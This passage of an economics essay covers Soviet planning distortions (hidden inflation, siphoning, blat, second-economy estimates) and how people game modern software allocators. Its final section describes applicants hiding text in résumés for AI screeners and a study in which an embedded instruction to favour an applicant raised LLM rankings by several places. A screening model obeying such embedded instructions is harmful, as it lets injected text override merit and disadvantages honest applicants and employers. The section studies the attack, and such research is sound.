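| Electric power | 8.9 | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Food industry | 5.8 | 5.1 | 0.7 |
| Fuels | 5.6 | 5.5 | 0.1 |

The official growth rate for machinery implies that output rose about 46-fold over 36 years, compared with about sevenfold at the CIA's rate. This gap is only as reliable as the CIA's method, which has had its critics, but it makes sense that the gap is larger for machinery than for coal. A ton of coal changes little from year to year, whereas machines change constantly and few outsiders know what a new one should cost.

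### How much a factory cheats

Harrison and Kim's model uses two curves to explain how much hidden inflation a factory chooses. The plan-setting curve contains every combination of price and quantity that satisfies the planner, such as 100 units at 10 rubles, 80 at 12.50 or 50 at 20. The effort-setting curve contains every combination the factory can reach with a given amount of work. Hiding inflation takes work too, since someone has to redesign the product and argue for the new price. Each extra unit of output takes more effort than the last, and so does each extra point of inflation. Workers receive a fixed wage if the factory meets its target and nothing if it doesn't, so the factory looks for the point on the plan-setting curve that takes the least effort.

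The model's equations allow a worked example. Let making *q* units take *q*²/100 hours, and let hiding inflation of *h* take 204.8*h*² hours. (The odd number makes the answer come out at 25 percent.) With a target of 100 units, the factory has to make 100/(1 + *h*), so its total hours are

100/(1 + *h*)² + 204.8*h*².

This is smallest when *h* is 0.25. The factory then spends 64 hours producing 80 units and about 13 hours hiding the price rise, while meeting the target honestly would take 100 hours. The table adds a higher target, and then inputs bought outside the plan that let the factory make 10 percent more in the same hours.

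| Situation | Target, units | Hidden inflation | Real output, units | Hours producing | Hours hiding | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cheating | 100 | 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Hidden inflation | 100 | 25% | 80 | 64 | 13 | 77 |
| Higher target | 120 | 31% | 91 | 84 | 20 | 104 |
| Extra inputs | 100 | 22% | 82 | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| Extra inputs, higher target | 110 | 25% | 88 | 64 | 13 | 77 |

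Plan tension is how demanding the targets are relative to the resources supplied. If the planner raises the target from 100 to 120, real output rises by only 14 percent, because the factory also cheats more. But if the workers have only 120 hours to give, they can't meet a target above about 131 even by cheating, and since a near miss pays nothing, they do best to stop working. Harrison and Kim compare this to the turmoil of Stalin's first industrial drive and Mao's Great Leap Forward. They see the opposite danger in the late 1980s. If a planner stops checking prices but still sets targets in rubles, factories can meet the plan by charging more and making very little.

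### Loyal corruption

Enterprises got the extra inputs in the table through siphoning, which they paid for with money that the plan had not given them. Shops sold building materials, car parts, electrical fittings and furniture, all of which a factory could use. Historians still don't know all the ways that enterprises got around the barrier between bank money and cash. Harrison and Kim estimate siphoning at 16 percent of retail sales of consumer goods in 1969, 23 percent in 1980 and 26 percent in 1989.

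Siphoning also helps explain why managers with soft budgets cared so much about money. Managers had to lobby for subsidies, which came with instructions about their use. Money from overcharging customers came with no instructions, so a manager could steal it or spend it on the factory. Harrison and Kim call taking illegal payments loyal corruption when managers use the money to fulfil the plan, and disloyal corruption when they keep it.

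Planners had reasons to tolerate the loyal kind of siphoning. In the table's fourth row, siphoned inputs raise real output from 80 to 82 units and lower hidden inflation from 25 to 22 percent, so the factory fulfils its plan with slightly more real output. Most of the gain goes to the workers, whose hours fall from 77 to 65. But a planner who suspects siphoning can raise the target to 110 and take the gain as output instead, which brings production to 88 units for the original 77 hours. Households lose the siphoned goods from the shops, and whether they get enough back depends on how well the factory uses them.

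The disciplinary files record this kind of tolerance. Inspectors found that the Yaroslavl tyre works had been trading tyres for groceries and other favours, and had accepted an order for Buick tyres, which it didn't normally make. The factory had met its targets, and its managers escaped severe punishment. Ministers said openly that a good manager would find a way when materials didn't arrive. Everyone knew this meant getting around the allocation system, and dishonest managers could always claim to have been doing the same.

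Harrison and Kim argue that high targets also limited theft. Workers usually knew if their manager was stealing, while planners could only suspect it. A manager with a hard target needed the workers' cooperation, and secured it by spending some of the illicit money on inputs that made their jobs easier. With an easy target, the manager could keep more of the money. In the mid-1970s Soviet leaders lowered the growth target and nearly halved planned investment growth, hoping that less pressure would improve quality and reduce waste. Growth slowed, while illegal earning seems to have increased only modestly. Harrison and Kim conclude that easier targets changed the amount of corruption less than its use, which shifted towards private gain.

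This is an attractive argument with thin evidence behind it. Harrison and Kim concede that nobody can measure the balance of loyal and disloyal acts, and tension itself has to be judged largely from what officials said they intended. Their main support is a change in what enterprises siphoned between 1980 and 1989. The share of clothing and footwear rose from 10.5 to 25.8 percent of sales and that of tobacco from 43.5 to 52.9, while cars slipped from 36.0 to 33.9 and furniture from 25.2 to 21.4. Goods for people gained on goods for production, as the argument predicts. But the figures begin several years after the targets fell, and they are residuals, the difference between what shops sold and what households told a survey they had bought. People tend to understate their smoking in surveys, which may be why nearly half of all tobacco seems to have gone to enterprises. (Some of it may really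 have done so, as Soviet managers did barter with cigarettes.)

Someone running an AI planner should therefore be wary of relying on high targets to prevent theft. The model explains why slack might encourage theft, but the Soviet data don't show how large the effect was.

### Shortages made for bribes

*Pervasive Shortages under Socialism* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) assumes that a ministry and its factories act together as one industry. In this model, the state takes nearly all official profits, so the industry's officials gain nothing from selling at the official price. They gain only from bribes, which people pay only for goods in short supply.

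In the market from section 1, where 100 units sold at an official price of 2 rubles, bribes could reach 100 rubles in total. If the industry cuts output to 60 units, buyers will pay 5 rubles a unit. The bribe then rises to 3 rubles a unit and the total to 180, the most the industry can collect at that official price. The official price is a cost to these officials because that part of the buyer's money goes to the state, so they would set it at zero if they could. If the planner raises it to 3 rubles to relieve the shortage, the industry collects the most in bribes by cutting output further, to 50 units, which leaves buyers with fewer goods.

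Shleifer and Vishny were responding to a gap in Kornai's account. Soft budgets could explain why factories ran short of steel, but not why households, which had hard budgets, had waited decades for cars. Siphoning explains much of that shortage. If about a third of cars sold through shops went to enterprises in the 1980s, soft budgets in industry could leave households short of cars too.

Archival evidence counts against this theory. Soviet firms generally pushed for higher official prices, and Harrison and Kim report that historians have yet to find a single firm that asked for a lower one. Because targets were set in rubles, a lower price meant making more units. A factory that owed the plan 1,000 rubles of output had to make 100 units at an official price of 10 rubles, but 200 at a price of 5. Shleifer and Vishny acknowledge that a quota would stop the industry from cutting output when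 prices rise, but they treat quotas as one possible constraint, whereas Soviet managers actually worked under them. Most of the archival evidence concerns industrial suppliers under Stalin, though, so it is a weaker guide to the people who controlled cars or flats in the 1980s.

Part of the bribery theory still holds in Harrison and Kim's own model once side payments become a regular source of income. Suppose buyers would pay 20 rubles a unit for the factory's 80 units, or 1,600 in total. Of this, 1,000 counts towards the plan and 600 is hidden. If the buyers can't buy elsewhere, cutting output to 60 might push the price to 30, for a total of 1,800 and a hidden income of 800. The factory then has an incentive to make less and hide more inflation, even if its manager spends every ruble on the plan. If the buyers can buy elsewhere and the price rises only to 21, the total falls to 1,260, and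 cutting output leaves the factory worse off.

So hidden inflation should be highest where customers are most captive. Harrison and Kim find this pattern among industries where inflation was about equally easy to hide. Hidden inflation was 5.6 percent a year in machinery, which had captive customers, and 1.1 percent in light industry, whose customers had more choice. But there are only nine industries, and they graded both the customers' choices and the ease of hiding by what they call informed guesswork. Some of the books they used for the grading were about hidden inflation, so the grades may reflect the inflation they were meant to explain. The result is useful mainly for deciding where to look first.

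### What better data would expose

A planner with modern records would catch many of these tricks. Banks in the 1930s could take six to nine months to notice false invoices, and in April 1934 a trust that made fire extinguishers drew 712,000 rubles on 75 faulty documents. Software can match an invoice to a delivery on the same day. It could detect that wool quality had fallen just after a decree made bad wool profitable, or that a factory kept meeting its plan on 40 percent of the supplies it said it needed. Itemised sales would show a shift towards overpriced products. Barter would be harder to detect, but a planner that tracked warehouses and lorries could detect coal leaving and roofing felt arriving. If it could also trace payments, it might establish whether a side payment bought spare parts or a fur coat, which Soviet investigators often couldn't do.

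These checks work by comparing records, so they fail if the people who keep the records collude. In *Forging Success*, Harrison (2010) found that accounting fraud by Soviet managers commonly involved a conspiracy. A customer who received 80 units might sign for 100 to protect next year's supply. More data helps here only if it comes from someone who doesn't depend on the supplier.

Information about quality has a similar weakness. A farm can check a tractor's weight and power on delivery, but it learns how long the tractor lasts and how much fuel it burns only by using it. A planner could collect that information from the farm without asking the factory, but the farm may not report problems if it fears that complaining would put its next tractor at risk.

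The cost of a new product is harder to determine, because at first only the producer has made one. Sensors could record the hours and materials that went into the first hundred machines, but not whether a factory trying to keep costs down would have used fewer. Planners can compare similar factories for established products, or look abroad, as Soviet leaders did with weapons, but they have no such comparison for a really new product.

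Capacity also depends on what people would do if they tried. If the factory that could make 120 units produces 100, then 103, then 106, a planner with perfect records still couldn't distinguish it from a factory working at full capacity and slowly improving.

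## Anticipating what households will do, and measuring it

Factories sent the planner reports that an inspector could compare with other reports, but households sent hardly any. No single household mattered much to the plan, but there were tens of millions of them, and most had something to trade, such as a garden, a skill or a job with access to goods that other people wanted. Different ways around the plan depended on different conditions, so an allocator can partly predict which ones its own rules will encourage.

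### Growing, moonlighting and taking

The simplest response to an empty shop was to grow food. In the small towns that Simis (1980) describes, state shops usually had no meat, fish or vegetables, and ordinary residents relied mainly on their gardens and the open market. Gardeners needed only land and time, and Soviet law let them sell any surplus. Sellers at the farmers' markets charged what buyers would pay. Greenslade reports that these markets accounted for 2.8 percent of retail food sales in Russia in 1976, 9 percent in Ukraine and 14 percent in Georgia.

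People also sold their labour. Gaddy (1991) studied this in *The Labor Market and the Second Economy in the Soviet Union*, using a survey of Soviet emigrants to the United States. The law fixed the working week at about 40 hours, and the 782 married men in the sample mostly reported official hours close to that. But many spent part of the shift queuing at shops or doing private jobs. Once Gaddy subtracted this time, most were working between 30 and 40 hours for the state, and some also had a second job. Both men and women moonlighted for longer when side work paid more per hour. A husband was less likely to moonlight if his wife earned well, and a wife was less likely to if her husband worked long hours in his main job. Gaddy's results also suggest that workers regarded stolen time and materials as part of their pay, so a manager who stopped the stealing would in effect have cut their wages.

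Much private work took place inside state workplaces. *The Second Economy in Consumer Goods and Services* (O'Hearn, 1980), which draws on Soviet legal writing and court cases, calls this the most widespread form of large-scale private activity. A television repairer might take an order at the state workshop and do the job at home, or do it at the workshop and hand over only part of the payment. According to a senior official of the state bank, workers did 35 to 50 percent of state enterprises' household service orders on the side.

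In manufacturing, the scheme could involve a chain of people. In O'Hearn's example, a workshop inside a factory makes women's blouses from stolen nylon on the factory's machines. The factory pays the workers' wages, and the workshop adds a premium from its profits. A middleman sells the blouses to employees of a state clothing shop, who resell them at a higher price. The shop may also receive official blouses from the same factory, some a little short because somebody took nylon from them for the workshop.

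This kind of production needs tools, materials and a respectable front, but not a shortage. People who get their nylon free can make a profit even at a price that clears the market. In the late 1970s, when petrol was not yet scarce, drivers sold the state's petrol for about five-sevenths of the official price. O'Hearn therefore expected higher state prices to hurt resellers but not private producers. Likewise, the market-clearing prices in section 2's digital planning proposals would not remove the profit from stolen inputs.

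Some people took finished goods. A Soviet press report in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *The Black Market and Shortages In State Stores* describes a journalist's investigation of empty shelves in Krasnodar around 1980. Officials pointed out that the territory had received 2.7 million toothbrushes in one month, and trade officials commonly blamed such shortages on hoarding by housewives. But the journalist had seen people openly stealing soap from a factory, and flea-market traders with plenty of goods that had evidently never reached a shop.

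### Resale, bribes and blat

Resale needs someone with time to queue, as well as a price gap. The journalist Renfrey Clarke describes a woman beside the queue at a late-Soviet shoe shop, holding up a pair of children's shoes. Clarke's companion guessed that she had just paid about 15 roubles for them, wanted 50, and would sell them once the shop ran out. O'Hearn lists street prices of three times the official price for imported shoes, five times for fish and furs, and forty times for a scarce prescription drug. These examples come from scattered reports, which probably favour extreme cases. In 1978, skipping the wait for an 8,000-rouble car added only a quarter to its price.

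Larger resellers kept contacts among shop and warehouse staff, who knew what was about to arrive. Staff could also take bribes from customers, as long as they could hide the sale from the queue. O'Hearn mentions long waiting lists for courses that trained shop assistants. An allocator could watch for the same thing today, because a rush of applicants for badly paid jobs that control something scarce suggests that those jobs pay in some other way.

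*Blat* also depends on control of scarce things, but it works through acquaintance. The standard account is *Russia's Economy of Favours* (1998) by the sociologist Alena Ledeneva, who interviewed Russians about how they had used it. A shop assistant puts aside a winter coat for a doctor, who pays the official price. Months later the doctor finds a hospital bed for the assistant's mother. Each has given the other access to something that belonged to the state. Neither named a price for the favour, and the return might have gone to a third person. Unlike a bribe, which a stranger can offer, *blat* requires a relationship that both sides expect to last. Ledeneva found that people tended to regard their own exchanges as helping friends and to use the word *blat* for other people's.

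This is why *blat* leaves so little evidence. The coat was in stock, the doctor paid the right amount, and the till and warehouse records agree. Only the person who would otherwise have bought the coat has lost anything, and that person doesn't know it. Even an investigator who also learned of the hospital bed would struggle to prove that one favour was given in return for the other.

Soviet law did not classify these activities by what they required. *Markets, Legal and Illegal* (Harrison 2004) summarises a scheme by the economist Aron Katsenelinboigen, a Soviet émigré, who grouped Soviet markets by colour, roughly from legal to illegal. State shops selling at state prices were red, state shops for second-hand goods were pink, and farmers' markets were white. Grey markets covered unlicensed private services and second-hand sales, as well as flats, fuel and spare parts. In brown markets,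 individuals sold stolen goods or goods they had bought cheaply to resell. If the sellers organised, the market became black, and after Stalin's time only black markets faced systematic repression.

The market colours indicate a household's risk of punishment fairly well, but they are a poor guide to what the plan lost. A worker who repaired a neighbour's tap in the evening and one who sold factory fuel were both in the grey market. *Blat* hardly fits the scheme because it has no price.

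### What each method counts

A small example shows why estimates of the second economy's size differ so much. The market from section 1 has 100 units, an official price of 2 rubles and a street price of 3. Suppose 40 units go to people in the queue, 20 to people who buy from resellers at 3 rubles, 20 to people who pay the assistant a bribe of 1 ruble, and 20 to the assistant's friends. Households also make another 20 units at home for their own use.

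Resale, bribes and *blat* each involved the same number of units, but a researcher who adds up payments between private people finds 60 rubles for resale, 20 for bribes and nothing for *blat*, a total of 80. Including the home-made units raises the total to 120 rubles if the researcher values them at the official price, or 140 at the street price. Only the home-made units add to output, because the state had already made the others.

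### Asking people who had left

One way to measure hidden activity is to ask people who no longer have to fear the consequences. Grossman and Vladimir Treml, an economist at Duke University, surveyed 1,007 families who had emigrated from Soviet cities, nearly all of them living in the United States. This is the survey Gaddy used. The questions covered each family's last normal year before the prospect of emigrating affected its finances, usually in the late 1970s. Families reported what they had earned privately and paid to private people, including tips and bribes, and whether they had used connections to get scarce goods. Respondents also estimated the side incomes of 36 occupations, and gave surprisingly high figures for directors of funeral parlours.

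The sample was far from typical. The adults were 52 percent Jewish and 24 percent Armenian, and the researchers found families by asking earlier respondents to suggest others. They tried to include more people from underrepresented groups and planned to reweight the answers. Reweighting can correct for having too many Armenians, but if emigrants were bolder than the neighbours who stayed behind, the reweighted answers would still make the second economy look too large.

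Another error works in the opposite direction. A customer who bought one of the nylon blouses in a state shop would have reported a purchase from the state. Grossman and Treml called such output "crypto-private" and warned that missing it could seriously understate the total.

### Household budgets in the archives

The Soviet statistical office also collected household accounts, which researchers could use once the archives opened. Shida (2011) describes how the accounts were collected in *ソ連構成共和国における第二経済、1969-1988年*, a study in Japanese of the second economy in the Soviet republics. About 60,000 families recorded what they earned and spent, and an official visited at least twice a month to go through the accounts. The records list purchases from state shops separately from purchases from other citizens, and include home-grown food that the family ate. They too miss crypto-private goods,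 and they omit the goods that enterprises siphoned from the shops.

Families had good reasons to be discreet, because the office chose them through their workplaces, and factory directors and party officials attended the meetings where long-serving families received gifts. In the Kharkov region, a quarter of the families had taken part for more than ten years. The historian Julie Hessler writes in *Appendix D. Household budget data and consumption trends* that families filled in their accounts after the fact, and that surviving records mix very precise figures with suspiciously round ones.

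Shida therefore treats the results as a lower bound, and the records give some idea of how much is missing. In 1969 purchases from other citizens made up 15.1 percent of household spending, but sales to other citizens made up only 5.6 percent of household income. Every ruble one citizen pays another is income for the recipient, so the two shares should be similar. The simplest explanation is that people were much more willing to report private purchases than private sales. Some of the gap may also come from sellers the survey missed, such as pensioners. The gap was widest in Central Asia and the Caucasus, which may mean more of the selling there was illegal.

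### How large it was

The table compares the main estimates. It includes an earlier survey of emigrants to Israel by the economists Gur Ofer and Aaron Vinokur, and two further archival studies, *Informal economy activities of Soviet households* (Kim, 2003) and *Russia's Informal Economic Growth* (Shida, 2017).

| Estimate | People and period | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ofer and Vinokur | City households, early 1970s | Private earnings; private purchases | 11.5% of income; 18.1% of spending |
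| Grossman and Treml | City households, late 1970s | Private earnings | 28–33% of income |
| CIA, from official statistics | All households, 1982 | Farm sales, other private earnings, income in kind | 12.3% of income |
| Kim | All households, 1969–1990 | Private purchases and home-grown food | 23% of spending |
| Kim | Soviet Union, 1969–1990 | Output missing from national accounts | 6.8% of national output |
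| Shida, 2011 | All households, 1969 and 1988 | Private purchases and home-grown food | 25.3%, then 16.8% of spending |
| Shida, 2017 | Russia, 1960–1990 | Private purchases and home consumption | 12.6% of national output |

Kim's two figures are compatible because household spending is only part of national output and resale moves existing goods around, as in the example above. The gap between the two emigrant surveys is harder to explain. The second economy might have grown during the 1970s, or the samples might have differed, but the archival studies make rapid growth unlikely.

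Gaddy reports that Treml also used the emigrant survey to estimate that adults in Soviet cities spent about 11.5 percent of their working hours in the second economy. Measuring hours avoids the problem of choosing a price, but an hour spent mending shoes then counts the same as an hour spent selling stolen furs.

Home-grown food matters even more when comparing republics. These figures from Shida's 2011 study are percentages of household spending, and the parts don't always add up exactly.

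| Republic | Bought privately, 1969 | Home-grown, 1969 | Total, 1969 | Bought privately, 1988 | Home-grown, 1988 | Total, 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 8.4 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 10.6 |
| Russia | 13.4 | 8.3 | 21.6 | 10.5 | 4.6 | 15.1 |
| Belarus | 12.6 | 18.3 | 30.9 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 15.4 |
| Lithuania | 13.8 | 18.4 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| Turkmenistan | 27.4 | 5.3 | 32.8 | 24.5 | 6.4 | 30.9 |
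| Uzbekistan | 31.5 | 6.3 | 37.8 | 24.3 | 6.8 | 31.1 |
| Moldova | 16.4 | 22.9 | 39.3 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 26.1 |
| Georgia | 28.0 | 15.3 | 43.3 | 27.5 | 8.9 | 36.4 |
| Soviet Union | 15.1 | 10.1 | 25.3 | 11.3 | 5.3 | 16.8 |

In 1969 Lithuania and Turkmenistan had second economies of almost the same size by this measure, but Lithuania's was mostly food that households grew and ate themselves, while Turkmenistan's was mostly people buying from one another. Over the next two decades Lithuania's total fell by more than a third, mainly because families relied less on home-grown food. A planner who saw only the totals might have attributed the fall to better policing. Kim and Shida left home-grown food out of their test of whether shortages and the informal economy reinforce each other, because the amount people grow depends closely on how developed a republic is.

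Before the archives opened, Greenslade used a rougher method, counting press reports of illegal economic activity. Of 324 reports, 20.3 percent came from Georgia, Armenia and Azerbaijan, which had 5.3 percent of the population. That agrees with the household budgets. But Uzbekistan, with 5.8 percent of the population, had only 2.8 percent of the reports, although its households bought more from private sellers than households almost anywhere else. Much of that buying was probably legal, and newspapers may also have covered Uzbekistan less. Measuring evasion by counting the people caught has a similar problem, because the count depends on how hard the authorities looked as well as how much evasion there was.

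### When legal income stops predicting purchases

Hidden income can also affect figures that nobody has a reason to falsify, such as income elasticity, which measures how much more people buy as their income rises. If people with 10 percent more legal income buy 8 percent more clothing, the elasticity is 0.8. If many people have illegal income, or buy their clothes on the black market, their legal income becomes a worse guide to what they buy in state shops, and the measured elasticity falls.

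Treml (1995), in *The Second Economy and the Destabilizing Effect of Its Growth*, reports work with Michael Alexeev that found a striking fall of this kind for several consumer goods in Russia and Ukraine between 1965 and 1989. They attribute it to the rapid growth of the illegal economy in the 1970s and 1980s. A great advantage of the method is that it doesn't rely on people admitting to illegal activity.

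However, it conflicts with the household budgets, in which the second economy's share of spending held steady or fell. Both could be right if illegal income, which families would have been least willing to report, grew while home-grown food and other legal activities shrank. But worsening shortages could have caused the same fall in elasticities without any growth in illegal income. When a shop gets one delivery of boots a month, purchases depend on who is there that day, and a higher salary doesn't help. The fall is therefore good evidence of problems in state shops, but weaker evidence of how much people earned illegally.

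### What an allocator could observe now

A modern allocator could observe some of this activity directly. Online resale listings would show it street prices, which Soviet researchers had to collect from anecdotes. If a flat with an official rent of 500 a month appears on a letting site at 1,200, the allocator learns roughly what the right to live there is worth. Asking prices can be higher than what people finally pay, but listings are still better for measuring the gap between official and street prices than for counting sublets, because one person may post the same flat several times. Listings also miss things that people can't easily hand to a stranger, such as a school place in a particular child's name.

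Payment records could reveal moonlighting and some bribes. A plumber who receives forty transfers a month from different households is probably working privately, but a single transfer to a housing officer could be a bribe or a share of a restaurant bill. People who know the allocator reads their transfers can pay in cash or goods. Soviet households often paid in vodka, and Grossman and Treml included survey questions about it.

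Location data would show whether a registered tenant sleeps in the flat or whether a worker leaves the site during a shift, but not whether someone at the right workbench is mending a private customer's television. Home production would mostly go undetected too. A family that buys fewer vegetables may have planted a garden or run out of money, and an allocator that confuses the two could cut a hungry family's ration.

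*Blat* would be the hardest to find, though an allocator might detect it in aggregate data. Suppose that acquaintances of the housing staff make up 2 percent of applicants with a given level of need but 10 percent of those who get a flat within a year. Some of these acquaintances probably had help, even if nobody can tell which ones. The test requires collecting data on who knows whom, and it misses favours that pass through a friend of a friend.

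Asking people may work better if the survey protects them. In 1965 the statistician Stanley Warner proposed a method called randomised response. In one simple version, each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails, so nobody else can tell what any one "yes" means. Suppose 60 percent say yes when asked whether they used a connection to get a flat. About 50 percentage points come from people who tossed heads. The other 10 come from the half who tossed tails and answered truthfully, so about a fifth of people used a connection.

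This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answers honestly. People also have to believe that nobody saw the coin, which is difficult if they are answering on the allocator's own app. Soviet officials were supposed to use the household accounts only for statistics, but families who kept them under their employer's supervision had reason to doubt this. People will have the same doubts about an allocator that surveys them about favours and also punishes them for those favours.

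## Anticipating how people will game allocation by software

The officials who ran Soviet allocation often decided similar cases differently, and petitioners could try to influence them. A formula gives the same result for the same entries, and an applicant may have nobody to persuade. But people who want the goods still have a reason to change the entries, or to change their behavior in ways that affect the entries.

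### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty score to decide who could get subsidised health insurance. Municipal staff went door to door asking about housing, schooling, earnings and possessions. A computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0, for the poorest, to 100. In towns, a family needed a score of 47 or less to qualify. The staff could not change the formula, but they carried out the interviews and entered the answers.

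Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. Without manipulation, scores just either side of the cut-off, such as 46 and 48, should be about equally common, and the records show no clear jump there until 1997. Some time after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the scoring formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998, disproportionately many scores fell just below the cut-off, and the jump grew over the next five years. Household surveys that weren't used to award benefits showed no jump.

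When Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, they mostly got the recorded scores, so the program worked and most of the cheating must have been in the answers. They found about 415,000 people whose answers closely matched those of other families in the same town and month, and 97 percent of these people scored below the cut-off. Some may really have been poor and lived in similar houses, but that can't explain one municipality, which recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day and gave them all a score of 31. The same supervisor and data-entry clerk handled all of those interviews.

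Households could also lie, but the jump was larger where mayoral elections were close, which suggests that local politicians were responsible. Before officials had the formula, many voters thought an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities did more interviews just before elections. Later, voters learned that they needed a low score, and officials knew how to produce one.

This case combines two Soviet practices, false reports and favours. The formula took the decision away from local officials, so the people who recorded the data became the ones who could grant favours. The formula also made it possible to lie more precisely, because a Colombian official could work out which answers would give a family 46 points, while Soviet factory managers who understated their capacity had to guess what planners would believe.

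### Padding jobs on shared computers

Users of a shared computing cluster submit jobs, and software called a scheduler divides the processors and memory among them. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) proposes a new rule for schedulers, partly because users had learned to cheat the old ones. One search company gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy, for example, 80 percent of the time, so users added loops that made the processors work without computing anything. A cloud provider set separate quotas for two kinds of task. When users found that the quota for one kind was low, they ran those tasks in slots meant for the other. The paper gives no figures for how many users did either of these things or how much harm it did.

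The empty loops resemble Soviet hoarding, since users held on to machines they didn't currently need. A factory could keep spare steel in a warehouse, but processor time can't be stored. Because the allocator measured use instead of taking requests, users had to waste processor time on their surplus machines to keep them.

Users can also get a larger share by inflating their requests. Ghodsi and colleagues give the example of a cluster with 100 processors and 100 gigabytes of memory, and two users whose tasks each need 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Memory runs out at 50 tasks, so an even split gives each user 25. If one user falsely claims to need 2 processors per task, a scheduler designed to keep as much of the cluster busy as possible will choose that user's tasks, because 50 of them appear to use all the processors and memory. That user can end up running all 50 tasks and the other none,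 while half the processors sit idle.

Soviet planners at least cut padded requests, whereas a scheduler that accepts requests as stated can allocate the whole cluster instantly. Ghodsi and colleagues propose a rule that finds the resource of which each user has the largest share, then equalizes those shares across users. Under this rule, both users in the example would still get 25 tasks despite the lie.

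### Drivers who log off together

Ride-hailing platforms such as Uber raise fares when passengers outnumber the available drivers in an area. In 2019 the Washington television station WJLA reported that drivers waiting at Reagan National Airport were switching off their apps together shortly before flights landed. The software registered a shortage of drivers and raised fares, and the drivers then switched their apps back on. The researchers Mareike Möhlmann and Lior Zalmanson had described the same tactic in 2017, after interviewing drivers in London and New York and reading posts on a drivers' forum.

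In 2020 Bloomberg reported that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees beside a Whole Foods shop. The software seemed to offer short-notice deliveries to the nearest driver, and a phone in a tree was slightly nearer than a driver in the car park. Couriers for the American delivery company DoorDash ran a campaign called DeclineNow, which urged members to refuse any order paying less than 7 dollars in the hope that the software would raise its offers.

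These are sideways deals, like those between Soviet managers, but the drivers have no goods to swap, and instead agree to hold back their labour. The airport tactic is closer to the deliberate shortages in Shleifer and Vishny's bribery theory. Unlike Soviet factories, the airport drivers had no output target to miss, and the platform raised its price within minutes of the shortage.

The software's quick response makes the tactic profitable and also easier to carry out. A human dispatcher might have noticed forty cars parked outside and asked why. The software raised fares after only a few minutes without available drivers, and drivers who can all see each other can hold out that long. If they were spread across a whole city, each would be tempted to go back online early and take the higher fare alone. The evidence comes from press reports and interviews, so it doesn't show how often the tactic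 succeeds.

### Applicants and AI screeners

Employers choosing among applicants also allocate scarce places by decision, and many now use AI models for the first sorting. People change their behaviour when they learn that AI will assess them, even if they know nothing about the model. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports twelve studies with 13,342 participants. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their own approach to tasks as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82) than those who expected a human. They seem to have believed that AI values analysis.

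A pilot with real applicants found a similar difference. Goergen and colleagues advertised an event-planning job on the freelancing site Upwork and received 278 applications. On a scale where 7 meant strongly analytical, freelancers averaged 4.41 when the advertisement mentioned an AI assessor and 4.02 when it mentioned a human. Upwork could not guarantee that the two groups were alike, so this is weaker evidence than the experiments. In another experiment, people assessed by an AI also described themselves as more analytical than people who were not assessed, which suggests that they were departing from how they usually see themselves.

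People may also change the work itself when software judges it. In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) paid 208 online workers to write captions for 20 pictures, with a bonus for each caption ranked in the top 30 percent. They told some workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions and others that a graduate student would. Captions written for ChatGPT were longer, averaging 251 characters instead of 229, and took less time, 85 seconds instead of 94. Captions of the same length were also worse when written for ChatGPT, whether people or a model graded them. Workers facing ChatGPT were about twice as likely to use outside tools, judging mainly by how often they pasted text.

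The instructions asked for captions that were interesting, effortful and accurate, and set no target for length. The workers apparently guessed that a machine would reward quantity, and responded like a Soviet factory meeting a target in tons. People can therefore distort their work to suit a measure that an allocator doesn't use, if they believe it does. Keeping the formula secret might encourage such guesses.

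### Text meant for the machine

Some applicants add text to their résumés for the screening software and hide it from human readers. The Star's *Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it* (2025) describes a British recruiter who found such a line only because he had changed the document's formatting. The staffing company ManpowerGroup told The Independent that one of its systems had detected hidden text in roughly 10 percent of the résumés it scanned, while the hiring platform Greenhouse put the figure at 1 percent of applications. Both figures leave out any hidden text the companies didn't detect.

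Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, tested how well this works. They had two models rank ten invented applicants for an IT support job, then added a sentence to one résumé and ranked the applicants again. The sentence either praised the applicant or instructed the model to favour them, without adding any qualifications. In some pools all ten applicants had five years' experience, and in others half had ten years. The table shows how many places the altered résumé rose on average.

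| Applicant | Added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the rest | Praise | 4.2 | 0.6 |
| Equal to the rest | Instruction | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Less experienced half | Praise | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Less experienced half | Instruction | 6.5 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that less experienced applicants can occasionally overtake better ones, which seems to understate a rise of 6.5 places. If those five applicants normally filled the bottom five places, they averaged eighth, and the rise would put them between first and second. GPT-4o-mini was much harder to manipulate, and neither model is among the strongest now in use, so the pattern matters more than the size of the effects.

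The gain shrank as more applicants used the trick, and with DeepSeek it had almost vanished once about eight in ten did. Applicants may still have reason to use it, because Baxi and colleagues measure the gain against a pool in which nobody cheats, not against staying honest while others cheat. Suppose ten applicants are equally good, and the software always ranks cheaters above honest applicants but otherwise ranks at random. A lone cheater comes first instead of averaging 5.5, a gain of 4.5 places. If all ten cheat, they average 5.5 again and nobody gains. But someone who stays honest while the other nine cheat comes last, so joining them is still worth 4.5 places. Soviet managers faced a similar choice when planners cut every request by the same fraction.

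A Soviet manager's *tolkach* had to find the right person in each supply office, and what worked on one official might fail with the next. But a hidden sentence that works on one hiring model may work at every employer that uses the model, and applicants can copy it for free. HRreview reports that the trick spread through TikTok and Reddit. Defences can also spread quickly, because a software supplier can update every customer's system at once. Suppliers have begun screening for hidden text.

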